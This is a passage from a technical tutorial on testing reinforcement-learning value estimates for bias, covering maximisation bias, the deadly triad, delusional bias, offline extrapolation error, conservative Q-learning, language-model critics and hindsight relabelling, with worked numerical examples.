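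This becomes the Q-learning target when $\beta = 1$ and the double Q-learning target when $\beta = 0$. The learner divides the variance of the action's return by the average variance for all actions in that state. It then sets $\beta$ to 0.25 if the ratio is above 1.25, 0.75 if the ratio is below 0.75, and 0.5 otherwise. For two actions with variances of 90 and 30, the ratios are 1.5 and 0.5, so the noisier action gets more of the double Q-learning correction.

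In a grid with a noisy, low-reward area and a false goal, ADDQ's values were much more accurate than those of either method it combines. On ten Atari games, it scored higher overall than both and never failed completely in a game, though each of them sometimes did. In the robot tasks, it did better than a single critic and the double Q-learning target, but much worse than the minimum of two critics.

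The variance of returns is an imperfect measure of the bias. More data shrinks the bias but leaves the true variance unchanged, so ADDQ keeps correcting noisy actions after their estimates have become accurate. This should do little harm, because by then the two tables hold nearly the same values and $\beta$ has little effect.

### Why high values can last longer than low ones

Recent theory gives reasons to expect overestimates to cause more trouble than underestimates. The maximum in a state can't be lower than the learned value of the truly best action. Underestimating a worse action therefore can't pull the target below its correct value, but overestimating any action can push the target up.

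Lee (2026), in *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, turns this into separate bounds on negative and positive errors. The bound on positive errors can shrink more slowly because it has to cover every policy the learner might switch to, while the bound on negative errors depends on a single optimal policy.

Lee's example has one state and two actions. Both actions give no reward and lead back to the same state, so both are worth 0. The discount factor is 0.9, the step size is 0.05, and the learner updates the first action 90% of the time and the second 10%. The first value starts at −20 and the second at 1. If we replace the random updates with their average effect, the first value rises above zero after 69 updates, while the second takes nearly 1,400 to fall by half. The target for both actions is 0.9 times the higher value, so the low value rises quickly while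 each update lowers the high value only slightly. The second value falls even more slowly because the learner updates it less often.

Lee stresses that the general result compares upper bounds. It does not prove that Q-values are too high on average, and in a particular run negative errors may last as long as positive ones. The analysis also assumes that the learner updates each action with a fixed probability, so it leaves out a greedy agent's tendency to test the actions it overvalues.

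Chen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing Q-learning with a learner that uses the same data but always follows an optimal policy. That learner never takes a maximum, so its values should not exceed those of Q-learning. Any limit on how far its values fall too low therefore also applies to Q-learning. Ignoring logarithms, the main term in this limit on underestimation is smaller than the one for overestimation by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$, which is 10 when $\gamma = 0.99$. Both terms shrink with the square root of the number of updates, so guaranteeing the same accuracy for overestimation would take 100 times as many updates. This result and Lee's apply to Q-values in tables, so they do not directly cover neural networks.

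### Testing whether the maximum is to blame

A positive value gap can have causes other than the maximum. The tester can check for the maximum's effect directly by training two learners on the same stored transitions, one with an ordinary target and one with a double Q-learning target. Both should have the same initial values and settings, and each version needs several runs. The tester then measures both value gaps with rollouts, as described earlier. If the ordinary learner's values are much too high and the double Q-learner's are close to the measured returns or below them, the maximum is the likely cause.

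If both learners overestimate by the same amount, the result is less clear. The two value functions may share their errors, as Double DQN's networks do, so the second can't correct the first. Training separate networks on separate halves of the data makes the test stricter, but it leaves each network with less data, which can make the values worse. On fixed data, both learners may also overvalue actions that rarely appear in the data, a problem covered in the section on training data.

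A quicker check is possible if two separately trained value functions, $Q^A$ and $Q^B$, already exist. For a sample of states, the tester finds the best action according to $Q^A$ and subtracts its value in $Q^B$ from its value in $Q^A$. For the ten roads, this gives 9.98 − 7 = 2.98 on average. The difference measures the effect of one maximum in the current values. It doesn't include any inflation that has already spread to both functions through earlier updates.

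The tester can also change the task without changing the true values, for example by adding exact copies of existing actions and estimating each copy's value separately. The copies give the agent nothing new to do, so any rise in the learned values comes from the learning process. With nine trips per road, the highest estimate should average 7 with one short road, 8.57 with two and 9.98 with ten. In a neural network, copies that share most of their parameters may also share their errors, which would hide the effect.

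The number of actions grows especially fast when one learner controls a team. Five agents with five actions each have 3,125 joint actions. If all actions are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of five estimates is 1.2 standard deviations too high on average, compared with about 3.6 for the highest of 3,125. But many team methods build joint values from the individual agents' values, so the errors are far from independent and the real effect may be smaller. The team studies by Pan and colleagues and in *QSIM*, mentioned earlier, avoided these assumptions by measuring the gap directly.

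Another control is to add noise with a mean of zero to the training rewards, which leaves the true values unchanged. If the value gap grows with the noise, the maximum is probably contributing to it. This holds only if the learner doesn't clip the noisy rewards, since clipping could change their mean.

The step size affects how much of this noise stays in the estimates. With a constant step size $\alpha$ and independent targets of variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of an estimate settles at $\sigma^2\alpha/(2-\alpha)$. For the short road, the standard deviation is 2.1 with $\alpha = 0.1$ and 0.64 with $\alpha = 0.01$, so a bias from noise should shrink to roughly a third. But a smaller step size also removes old errors more slowly, which is why the roulette player did worst with the step size that shrank fastest. The tester should therefore wait until the values have stopped changing at each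 setting before comparing them.

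## Checking for errors from function approximation and bootstrapping

Double Q-learning corrects for the bias from taking a maximum, but the learner still computes values with a network and updates them towards other estimates. Both can make Q-values wrong even if the agent has only one action in every state.

### One update, many values

Because a network's Q-values share parameters, updating one of them also moves others. Suppose the learner updates the state-action pair $x$ with step size $\alpha$, and $\delta$ is the target minus the current estimate. The value of any other pair $y$ then changes by about

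$$\Delta Q(y) \approx \alpha\,\delta\,\nabla Q(x)\cdot\nabla Q(y)$$

where $\nabla Q(x)$ lists how strongly each parameter affects $Q(x)$. The product is large when the network treats the two pairs alike. This lets the agent generalise from one screen to similar ones, but it can also spoil values that were already accurate, which Tasdighi, Akgül and colleagues (2023), in *PAC-Bayesian Soft Actor-Critic Learning*, call catastrophic interference.

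The interference is most dangerous when $y$ supplies the target for $x$. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with an example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997). In the example, a first state leads to a second, and every reward is zero. The learner has a single weight $w$ and values the first state at $w$ and the second at $2w$, so the correct weight is 0.

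Let $w = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. The target for the first state is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the update raises $w$ to 1.08. But this also raises the second state's value to 2.16 and the next target to 1.944. The estimate was 0.8 below its target before the update and is 0.864 below it afterwards. In general, each update gives

$$w \leftarrow w\left[1 + \alpha(2\gamma - 1)\right]$$

so $w$ grows without limit whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.5. After 100 updates it is about 2,200. In a table, the second state's value would have stayed at 2, and the first would have settled at 1.8.

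Whether $w$ grows depends on how often the learner updates each state. Suppose the second state nearly always leads back to itself, so each update there multiplies $w$ by about 0.96. An agent that learns from its own visits updates the second state many times for each update of the first, and $w$ shrinks to 0. But if the learner updates both states equally often, each pair of updates multiplies $w$ by about 1.04, and the values still diverge. This second case is off-policy learning, because the data don't reflect how often the policy being evaluated visits each state. Sutton and Barto call the combination of off-policy learning, function approximation and bootstrapping the "deadly triad".

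A target network only slows the growth here. While the target network's weight stays at $w = 1$, the first state's value moves towards 1.8, and after the next refresh it moves towards 3.24.

Layer normalisation, a common addition to later networks, acts on the cause more directly. It rescales the activations in a hidden layer to a standard size. If the final layer computes values from a list of features $\phi(s)$, one update multiplies the error $\delta$ by

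$$1 + \alpha\left[\gamma\,\phi(s)\cdot\phi(s') - \phi(s)\cdot\phi(s)\right]$$

In the example, the features are 1 and 2, so the bracket is 1.8 − 1 = 0.8 and the error grows. If every feature list is normalised to length 1, the bracket can't exceed $\gamma - 1$, which is negative, so small updates shrink the error. This argument covers one repeated transition with fixed features. In a real network, the features change too and updates from other transitions interfere, so normalisation doesn't guarantee that the error shrinks.

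*Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (Zhang, Yao and Whiteson, 2021) proves convergence for several simpler, linear methods that otherwise diverge. It modifies the target network's update rule and adds ridge regularisation, a penalty on large weights. The penalty also shifts the solution the methods converge to, so stable values may still be wrong.

### The deadly triad in Atari games

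Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues tested whether deep networks diverge in the same way. They trained DQN variants on 57 Atari games, using 336 combinations of settings with three runs of each. They counted a run as "soft divergence" if any Q-value exceeded the usual limit of 100 in absolute value.

Values did not grow without limit in any run. They often rose above a million but typically fell back below 100. With one extra learnable parameter, the values in the two-state example also grow at first, then converge to 0.

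The study also separated the effect of taking a maximum from that of the target network. Plain Q-learning, with neither correction, soft-diverged in 61% of runs. A variant that chose the next action with the target network but valued it with the current network soft-diverged in 33%. This variant reduced maximisation bias but still bootstrapped on values that each update could disturb. The two methods that valued the next action with the target network were the most stable.

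| Change | Runs beyond 100, Q-learning | Runs beyond 100, Double DQN |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 10 steps of reward before bootstrapping | 94% to 21% | also fell |
| From small to larger networks | 53% to 67% | about 10% throughout |
| From uniform to strongly prioritised replay | 52% to 77% | 2% to 23% |

Prioritised replay draws transitions with large errors more often, which makes the data more off-policy. Larger networks were less stable, which surprised the researchers, who had expected them to behave more like tables. The larger networks still scored higher.

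Agents with unrealistic Q-values usually played worse, but some Q-learning agents played reasonably well with values around 1,000, presumably because the actions were still ranked correctly. The threshold for soft divergence also misses moderate errors, such as a Q-value of 60 for an action worth 5.

Training settings also affect these errors. Chen, Schomaker and Wiering (2021), in *An Investigation Into the Effect of the Learning Rate on Overestimation Bias*, trained networks on mazes of 100 and 1,000 states. Q-learning overestimated values at high learning rates but not at low ones, and lowering the rate during training usually improved final performance. Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, found that networks can lose their ability to fit new targets over long training, which she calls capacity loss. If a freshly initialised network fits the current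 targets much better than the agent's own network does, capacity loss is a likely cause.

### Choices that no single policy can make

Function approximation also limits which policies the agent can follow. *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier, 2018) shows that Q-learning does not account for this limit. Each update chooses the best next action independently of other updates, so the values may rely on a combination of choices that no single setting of the network's parameters could produce. The paper calls the resulting error delusional bias.

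Their example has four states in a row and two actions, which we can call "stop" and "continue". Continuing leads to the next state, and continuing from the fourth state ends the episode with a reward of 2. Stopping ends the episode with no reward, except in the first state. There it pays 0.3 and then, with probability 0.1, moves the agent to the fourth state instead of ending the episode. There is no discounting. The learner has only two parameters:

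| State | Learned value of stopping | Learned value of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| First | $\theta_2$ | $0.8\,\theta_1$ |
| Second | 0 | $0.8\,\theta_1$ |
| Third | 0 | $-\theta_1$ |
| Fourth | $\theta_2$ | $-\theta_1$ |

Always continuing would earn 2, but no greedy policy does this, because the agent continues from the second state only if $\theta_1$ is positive and from the third only if it is negative. The parameters $\theta_1 = -2$ and $\theta_2 = 0.5$ produce the best policy available, which stops in the first state and continues from the fourth, earning 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5.

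Q-learning doesn't stay at those parameters. The learned value of continuing from the second state is −1.6, but its target is the best value in the third state, which is 2, so the update raises $\theta_1$. The target was high because of the value of continuing from the third and fourth states, and raising $\theta_1$ lowers that value. With an agent that acts at random half the time, the conflicting updates settle at $\theta_1 \approx -0.235$ and $\theta_2 \approx 0.279$. In the fourth state, stopping then has a higher learned value (0.279) than continuing (0.235), so the agent gives up the reward of 2 and earns only 0.3 on average.

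The two-parameter function can represent the better policy, so the function alone does not explain why Q-learning misses it. Lu and colleagues show that Q-learning finds that policy if the learner skips the conflicting updates.

The value gap would hardly reveal the problem, because at the start the agent predicts 0.279 and earns 0.3. To find the error, the tester has to force the agent to continue from the fourth state, where the learned value is 0.235 and the return is 2.

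More data and larger networks don't remove delusional bias in principle, because any network of fixed size has some combination of choices that it can't represent. It is less clear how much the bias matters in large networks. Lu and colleagues solve the problem exactly by storing several values for each action, each with the set of policies that would justify it, and discarding values whose sets become empty. *ConQUR* (2020) points out that their algorithms keep Q-values in tables rather than using a network to generalise. *ConQUR* instead adds a training penalty for targets that conflict with earlier choices, which takes less computation but only encourages consistency.

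### How small errors add up

Long tasks can turn small errors into large ones. Suppose each update target has the same error $b$, for whatever reason. With $k$ steps left, the value has its own error plus the discounted error of the next value, which adds up to

$$b\left(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{k-1}\right) = b\,\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}$$

For $b = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the value is 0.1 too high on the last step, 6.3 too high with 100 steps left and almost 10 too high in a very long task. Errors with random signs add up to much less. If they were independent with a standard deviation of 0.1, their discounted sum would have a standard deviation of only 0.7.

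A multi-step target reduces the number of estimates in the chain. It adds up $n$ observed rewards before it uses a learned value:

$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_n + \gamma^n \max_{a'} Q(s_n, a')$$

If each target still has an error of 0.1, 64-step targets bring the limit down from 10 to $0.1/(1 - 0.99^{64})$, or about 0.21.

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025), Park, Frans and colleagues tested this on a "combination lock", a row of states that each have one correct action out of two. The correct action moves the agent forward and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal. They trained DQN with 1-step and 64-step targets on locks of 256 to 4,096 states, using stored data with uniform coverage so that missing data could not explain the results.

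As the locks got longer, the 1-step agent's performance fell faster than the other agent's. Its Q-values were also much further from the exact values, although both agents matched their own update targets about equally well. Within an episode, the errors grew with distance from the end, as the sum predicts. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target networks helped little or not at all, though Park and colleagues concede that some untested combination of settings might still work.

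They then tested four standard methods on four simulated robot tasks, such as rearranging eight cubes and steering a humanoid through a giant maze, with up to a billion stored transitions per task. To remove other difficulties, they gave the agents exact states instead of images and left out goals that might need generalisation beyond the data. None of the methods solved all four tasks. One of them, a version of Soft Actor-Critic that also imitates the data, still didn't solve them all with a network of 591 million parameters.

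Switching that method to multi-step targets without changing the network size improved its results on many of the tasks. But results on the eight-cube task improved only when the researchers also split the policy in two, with one part choosing intermediate goals and the other choosing actions to reach them. In a long task, the policy has a complicated mapping to learn even if the Q-values are perfect, so poor performance isn't always a sign of bad values. The researchers' own method, SHARSA, shortens both the chain of value estimates and the task the policy has to learn. It was the only method to make real progress on all four tasks, though it didn't fully solve them either.

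### The old policy in multi-step targets

Multi-step targets have their own bias, because the observed rewards come from the policy that produced the data. Suppose half of the van's stored trips from the yard took the long road, and the van now always takes the short one. A 1-step target uses the current value of the short road and gives −1 + 0.9 × 7 = 5.3. A 2-step target uses the observed rewards, so it averages −1 + 0.9 × 6 = 4.4. More data from the old policy will not remove this 0.9 error.

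Importance weights could correct for the old choices, but they multiply over successive steps, as in off-policy evaluation. Park and colleagues note that their multi-step methods assume the stored behaviour is close to optimal within short segments. The Atari agents probably came closer to this condition because they kept adding recent play to their replay buffers. In the Atari study, 10-step targets gave fewer unrealistic values and better scores.

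Cutting the data into short segments can also remove the information that distinguishes a good policy from a bad one. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that this can happen in simple deterministic environments, even with unlimited data. For example, a yard might have two exits that each give a reward of −1, with one leading to a later reward of 7 and the other to a later reward of 5. A learner trained on only the first step, with no value attached to where that step ends, can't tell the exits apart.

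### Critics in language-model training

Developers also use critics to train language models, which write text one token, or small piece, at a time. In the work below, the model solves mathematics problems and gets a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The state is the problem plus the text so far, and the action is the next token or the next step of reasoning. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common training method, uses a critic to estimate the state value $V(s)$, which here is the probability that the model will reach a correct final answer from that state.

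A state value describes a situation before the agent chooses an action, while a Q-value describes one particular action. In this setting the two are closely linked. Adding a token always gives the same new text, and only the final answer earns a reward, so before the last step

$$Q(s,a) = V(s') \qquad\text{and}\qquad Q(s,a) - V(s) = V(s') - V(s)$$

The change in state value therefore measures how much better an action was than the model's average choice.

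These critics are useful for diagnosis because they avoid several of the other causes. Their updates contain no maximum, and in the studies below they don't bootstrap, because they learn from the final reward rather than from another estimate. A tester can also restart from any point in the text and sample new completions.

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) compared a critic's estimates with the average result of 256 completions from each step, using a 7-billion-parameter model on competition problems. The share of estimates within 0.05 of the average rose to 65% during training. Even a perfect critic would sometimes miss this margin, because the average itself varies by chance. When the true probability of success is 0.5, the average has a standard error of 0.03 and differs from the true probability by more than 0.05 about 11% of the time.

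The critic did worse on the ranking test. When the model proposed five possible next steps, the critic picked the best one at close to the rate of chance for most of training. Near ties can't fully explain this, although some comparisons were close because many steps barely change the probability of success. Averages of just nine completions identified the best step much more reliably. A standard measure of fit had not revealed the problem. The critic explained 70% to 90% of the variance in returns, but a critic could probably achieve much of that by telling easy problems from hard ones.

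More recent critics have similar weaknesses. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, kept the policy fixed and trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its success, ten times for each size. The average error was about the same at every size and varied sharply between runs. They argue that a single pass through a network may be too little computation for this kind of prediction. Their alternative critic, which writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10, was more accurate and improved with size. They also found that GPT-5, though a strong problem solver itself, estimated values poorly without enough information about the model solving the problem.

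In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a PPO critic's estimate moves in the same direction as the measured probability of success between points in a solution. It did so 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end. In one solution, a false claim cut the measured probability by 0.99, while the critic's estimate rose by 0.04. Their own critic adds up a contribution from each token instead of estimating each state separately. With the policy held fixed, it got the direction right 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a standard critic with the same training loss. Two models trained with the new critic scored 7.0 and 8.4 points higher in mathematics than with PPO, but the critic's small gain in accuracy makes it hard to say why.

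As in the backgammon experiment, fairly accurate state values can still rank the options badly. PPO can tolerate this to some extent because it also uses the actual final reward, and its critic serves mainly as a baseline. An agent that acts greedily on Q-values lacks this protection, so if its values ranked actions no better than chance, it would in effect choose at random.

### Separating the causes

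The tester can check for bootstrapping errors by training a second, initially untrained network of the same design on full observed returns. To collect these returns, the agent takes a random first action from each of many states and then follows the greedy policy to the end of the episode. The tester then compares both networks' predictions with returns from new episodes. If only the original network is wrong, the cause is probably bootstrapping or the data it learned from. If both are wrong, the cause may be the network design, its inputs or the amount of data, as with the language-model critics. The results apply only to the current policy, so the tester has to repeat the comparison when the policy changes much.

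An easier test is to vary the number of steps, $n$, in the target. The tester trains agents with, for example, 1, 3 and 10 steps and measures the gap between each agent's learned values and its measured returns. If the gap shrinks as $n$ grows, errors were probably adding up through bootstrapping. If it widens, the cause may be actions in the stored data that an older policy chose. In that case, repeating the test with only recent transitions should reduce the widening.

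Shortening the task, as Park and colleagues did with their locks, is more informative than lowering the discount factor. Going from $\gamma = 0.99$ to 0.9 cuts both the limit of the accumulated error and the largest possible return by a factor of ten. The agent may also play better with a lower discount factor for other reasons. Lu and colleagues found cases where, because of delusional bias, training with a discount factor of 0 worked better than training with a factor of 1, even though the test counted all rewards in full.

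A tester can plot the value gap against the number of steps left without extra training. Accumulated error is small near the end of an episode and grows with distance from it, levelling off if there is discounting. Maximisation bias can produce the same curve, so the tester should first switch to a double Q-learning target. The critic's errors in *VinePPO* followed the opposite pattern, growing as the solution progressed. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble the training data while later ones are more varied, which would make this a failure to generalise.

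## Checking whether the training data support the value

Generalising to an action is hardest when the training data contain nothing similar. Even if the test environment is the same as the training environment, a Q-value can be wrong because of which transitions the learner stored or how it labelled them.

### Values for actions missing from the data

Suppose the van's yard now leads to a single road, and the van chooses its speed there. Its log contains trips at 30, 40 and 50 km/h, with rewards of 3, 4 and 5. A critic that fits a straight line to these rewards matches the log perfectly and assigns a value of 12 to a speed of 120 km/h. But the van crashes at that speed and receives a reward of −20.

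The log contains many departures from the yard, but their learned value is wrong too. The update target uses the highest Q-value on the road, which is 12 for driving at 120 km/h, so setting out is valued at −1 + 0.9 × 12 = 9.8. The greedy van sets out, drives at 120 km/h and gets a return of −1 + 0.9 × (−20) = −19, which is 28.8 less than predicted.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) call this extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. The error enters through the learning target whenever the policy's next action is rare in the data or missing from it. A van that still collects data would correct the error on its first fast trip, but a van that learns from a fixed log never takes that trip, so nothing corrects the value of 12.

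Too few examples of an action can also cause errors. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that Q-learning with a table on a fixed dataset converges to the optimal values of a different environment, in which every transition probability equals its frequency in the data. An action that the data lack simply keeps its initial value. The learned value of a policy then differs from the true one by

$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_{s'}\left(p_{\text{data}} - p_{\text{true}}\right)\left(r + \gamma V(s')\right) + \gamma\sum_{s'} p_{\text{true}}\,\Delta(s')$$

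where $V(s')$ is the learned value of the next state under the policy and $\Delta(s')$ is its error. For the original short road after nine trips without a flood, the first sum is (1 − 0.9) × 10 + (0 − 0.1) × (−20) = 3, which is the overestimate found earlier. In a deterministic environment, one recorded transition per state and action is enough to make the first sum zero. With chance, the frequencies may never match exactly.

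A network may also fit rare transitions badly, because its loss gives most weight to the most common ones. If 99% of the log comes from slow driving, the network may fit fast driving badly even though the log has some examples of it.

### One agent learning from another's buffer

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much this matters on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, by training DDPG agents only on transitions that another DDPG agent had collected.

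| Dataset | How the other agent collected it |
|---|---|
| Final buffer | A million steps of training with heavy exploration noise |
| Concurrent | A million steps with less noise, shared with the second agent as they arrived |
| Imitation | A million transitions from an already trained expert |

The second agent did much worse than the first on every dataset, and its value estimates were unstable or kept growing. The concurrent test is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and data. The second agent still did worse in every trial, while the first agent's estimates stayed stable. The main difference was that the first agent's own actions went into the buffer, so it could discover which of its values were too high.

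Expert data didn't help. The imitating agent soon assigned high values to actions the expert never took, switched to those actions and failed to learn the task. A dataset of good behaviour contains few bad actions, so the critic gets little evidence that they are bad.

These agents had a single critic and none of the later stabilising methods, so the size of their failures reflects the methods of the time. The problem also occurred with discrete actions. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested several methods on Atari data from a single policy. The existing methods scored below both that policy and a DQN agent that collected its own data. The methods that performed best also had stable value estimates.

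One remedy is to limit which actions can enter the target. When Q-values are stored in a table, the learner takes the maximum only over actions that the data contain for that state. For the van, this excludes 120 km/h, so the value of setting out is −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5, which is correct for a van that drives at 50 km/h. For continuous actions, Fujimoto and colleagues trained a second model to propose actions similar to those in the data. Their method, BCQ, matched or beat the policy that collected the data on every dataset, and its values were far more stable.

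### Values that are deliberately too low

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar, Zhou, Tucker and Levine introduced in 2020, leaves every action available but lowers the values of actions that are rare in the data. In its usual form, the learner minimises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_s\left[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{data}}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(Q(s,a)-y\right)^2\right]$$

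The logarithm is a smooth version of the highest value in the state, so minimising it pushes high values down. The next term pushes the values of recorded actions back up, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of both terms. The last term is the ordinary squared distance from the update target $y$.

We can work out the effect at the original fork. Let $\beta(a)$ be an action's share of the data, and let $p(a)$ be proportional to $e^{Q(a)}$, so that $p$ is a policy that favours high values. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

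$$Q(a) = y(a) - \lambda\left[\frac{p(a)}{\beta(a)} - 1\right]$$

An action loses value if it is more frequent under $p$ than in the data. With $\lambda = 1$ and enough trips for the average payments to be accurate, the values converge to the following.

| Short road's share of the data | Learned value, short road (true value 7) | Learned value, long road (true value 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.5 | 5.5 |
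| 10% | 4.6 | 5.3 |

When short trips are rare, the learned value is higher for the wrong road. The long road's value is also slightly too high, so a conservative method doesn't make every value too low. It does lower the average value under $p$, which is 5.0 in the second row, compared with a true average of 5.7 for the same policy. If the data contained no short trips, nothing in the data would stop the short road's value from falling, although in a network the shared parameters may limit the fall.

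Conservative Q-learning (CQL) accepts underestimates because overestimates do more harm on fixed data. An overestimate can lead the agent to choose a bad action, which is worse than missing a good one. A negative value gap is therefore expected in a CQL agent and isn't in itself a sign of a fault, but it makes the Q-value unreliable as a forecast of the return.

Very low values cause trouble if the agent later starts to collect its own data. Suppose its best-known action is worth 5 but has a learned value of −20. If it tries a poor action and receives 1, that action now looks much better than anything it knows, and the agent may abandon a good policy. Calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL), which Nakamoto and colleagues introduced in 2023, prevents this with a floor. It replaces $Q(s,a)$ inside the logarithm with

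$$\max\left(Q(s,a),\,V_{\text{ref}}(s)\right)$$

where $V_{\text{ref}}$ is the value of a reference policy, usually the one that collected the data. Once a Q-value drops below this floor, the penalty no longer pushes it down.

With 10% short trips, the reference value at the fork is 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.2. The short road's value then settles at 5.2 instead of 4.6, and the long road's at 5.4. The van still takes the wrong road, so the floor improves the scale of the values but doesn't guarantee the right ranking.

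Accumulated error can hinder learning from fixed data even when coverage is good, as it did in the 2025 study by Park and colleagues, where the combination locks had uniform coverage. A tester who finds good coverage should still check for this error.

### How an entropy bonus can start divergence

A training objective that rewards randomness can by itself lead an agent to query actions that its training data cover poorly. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) shows this with Soft Actor-Critic, whose entropy coefficient sets the size of the bonus for random actions.

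Their task has one state and actions between −5 and 5. The reward has two peaks, at −2 and 2. They filled the replay buffer with actions between −3 and 0 and let the agent collect no more, so the data covered only the left peak.

With an entropy coefficient of 0.1, the critic overestimated values outside the data, but this did no harm because the policy was narrow enough that it rarely sampled those actions. It learned to act near the left peak. With a coefficient of 0.15, the policy started out spread over the whole range, so the critic's targets included many actions that were not in the data, and its values diverged. The policy drifted to the right, where the critic's values were rising, and no longer reflected the real rewards. It did not settle on the right peak, which the data contained no evidence of.

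So the same buffer supported one policy and not another. This is a single toy task built to show the effect, so 0.15 isn't a general threshold. But it shows that checking a buffer once isn't enough. If a developer changes the entropy bonus, the tester has to check whether the buffer covers the actions that the new policy samples.

Hussing and colleagues wanted higher entropy for a different reason, to make separate training runs produce similar behaviour. Their method, QED, raises the entropy coefficient in states where two critics disagree. They tested it on 18 simulated control tasks with two versions of Soft Actor-Critic. One had layer normalisation, which they say keeps values from diverging but doesn't fully solve the problem of unfamiliar actions. The other also trained its critics on transitions from a learned model, which can supply examples the buffer lacks. At the strongest setting,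 the first version lost more than 10% of its performance and the second about 5%. This fits the idea that higher entropy hurts performance more when the training data have poor coverage, but the two versions also differed in other parts of their training.

### Failed attempts relabelled as successes

Even when a buffer covers an action well, its labels can mislead the learner. Hindsight experience replay (HER), which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, is for agents that learn a value $Q(s,a,g)$ for each of many goals $g$ and typically receive a reward only when they reach the goal. If a robot pushes a block to the wrong spot, HER also stores the attempt as if that spot had been the goal. The robot can then learn from a failure that would otherwise have given it no reward.

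Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, describe the usual rule for choosing a transition's goal. When the learner draws a transition, it keeps the original goal with probability $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is usually 4 or 8. Otherwise, it replaces the goal with a later state from the same attempt.

HER is still widely used. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) describes it as the most common form of goal relabelling. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same idea to vision-language-action models, which turn images and written instructions into robot movements. The method relabels a model's failed attempts with the tasks they happened to accomplish.

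Relabelling causes bias when the outcome depends on chance. Suppose an agent makes 100 one-step attempts at a goal that its action reaches 10% of the time. It succeeds 10 times and fails 90 times. With $k = 4$, the learner uses each attempt once with its original goal and four times with its actual outcome as the goal. The 10 successes become 50 successes for this goal. The 90 failures still count only once each because their relabelled copies belong to other goals. The training data for this goal therefore contain 50 successes in 140 samples, and the learner estimates a success rate of about 36% instead of 10%.

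In general, a true success rate of $p$ turns into

$$\frac{(k+1)\,p}{1+kp}$$

With $k = 8$, the 10% becomes 50%. A rate of 100% stays at 100%, so an action that always works causes no bias.

These figures count only attempts aimed at this goal. Attempts aimed at other goals that happen to end at this one add more successes and no failures. *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* (Blier and Ollivier, 2021) gives an extreme case, in which an added action sends the agent to a random place and freezes it there for the rest of the episode. Suppose there are 100 places and the agent makes 10,000 such jumps with random goals. About 100 jumps aim at any given place, and one of them succeeds. About 99 of the other jumps also land there by chance. With $k = 4$, each of these 100 landings adds four relabelled successes, or 400 in total. The training data for that place then contain 401 successes in 500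 samples, or 80%, for an action that works 1% of the time.

Blier and Ollivier prove that HER overestimates this action for every goal, in any finite environment that includes it. They also prove that HER is unbiased in deterministic environments where the agent can reach every goal from every state. An action in a given state always has the same result in these environments, so relabelling can't favour lucky outcomes. This helps explain why HER works well in many simulated robot tasks.

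Some related methods leave out failures. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) criticises goal-conditioned supervised learning, which directly imitates relabelled attempts, because it never uses a failure as evidence that the actions were wrong for the original goal. In the example, the data for that goal would not include the 90 failures.

### Correcting the labels

An early correction, *ARCHER* (2018), gives relabelled experience more aggressive rewards than real experience. It attributes the bias to a different assumption, that the agent would have chosen the same action if it were pursuing the new goal. But Q-learning can learn from actions that its current policy wouldn't choose, so this assumption doesn't explain the 36%, which comes from selecting the outcomes.

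USHER, a method by Schramm and colleagues, instead reweights the samples. In the example, successes make up 35.7% of the samples but should make up 10%, so each gets a weight of 0.1/0.357 = 0.28. Failures make up 64.3% but should make up 90%, so each gets a weight of 1.4. The weighted counts are 14 successes and 126 failures, which gives the correct success rate of 10%.

A real learner doesn't know the true rates, so USHER trains a second network output to predict where the agent will end up. This is a successor representation, the same kind of record as a belief map. USHER also keeps the goal that guides the agent's actions separate from the goal that determines its reward, and it mixes in goals drawn at random from the whole goal space. Without these, calculating some weights would mean dividing by zero.

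Schramm and colleagues compared it with HER in several tasks:

| Task | HER | USHER |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with a risky shortcut | Overestimated the shortcut and took it | Learned correct values and took the safe route |
| Car at a traffic light | Ran the red light | Waited |
| Throwing a ball, with wind half the time | 55% success | 75% success |
| Simulated wheeled robot | About 50% success | Nearly 100% success |
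| The same robot in the real world | 4 of 10 goals | 6 of 10 goals |

The grid is the clearest test of the learned values because its correct values are known. Ordinary Q-learning also learned them, which suggests that relabelling caused HER's error. With only ten goals, the difference on the real robot could easily be due to chance. In three deterministic robot-arm tasks, USHER matched HER, as the theory predicts.

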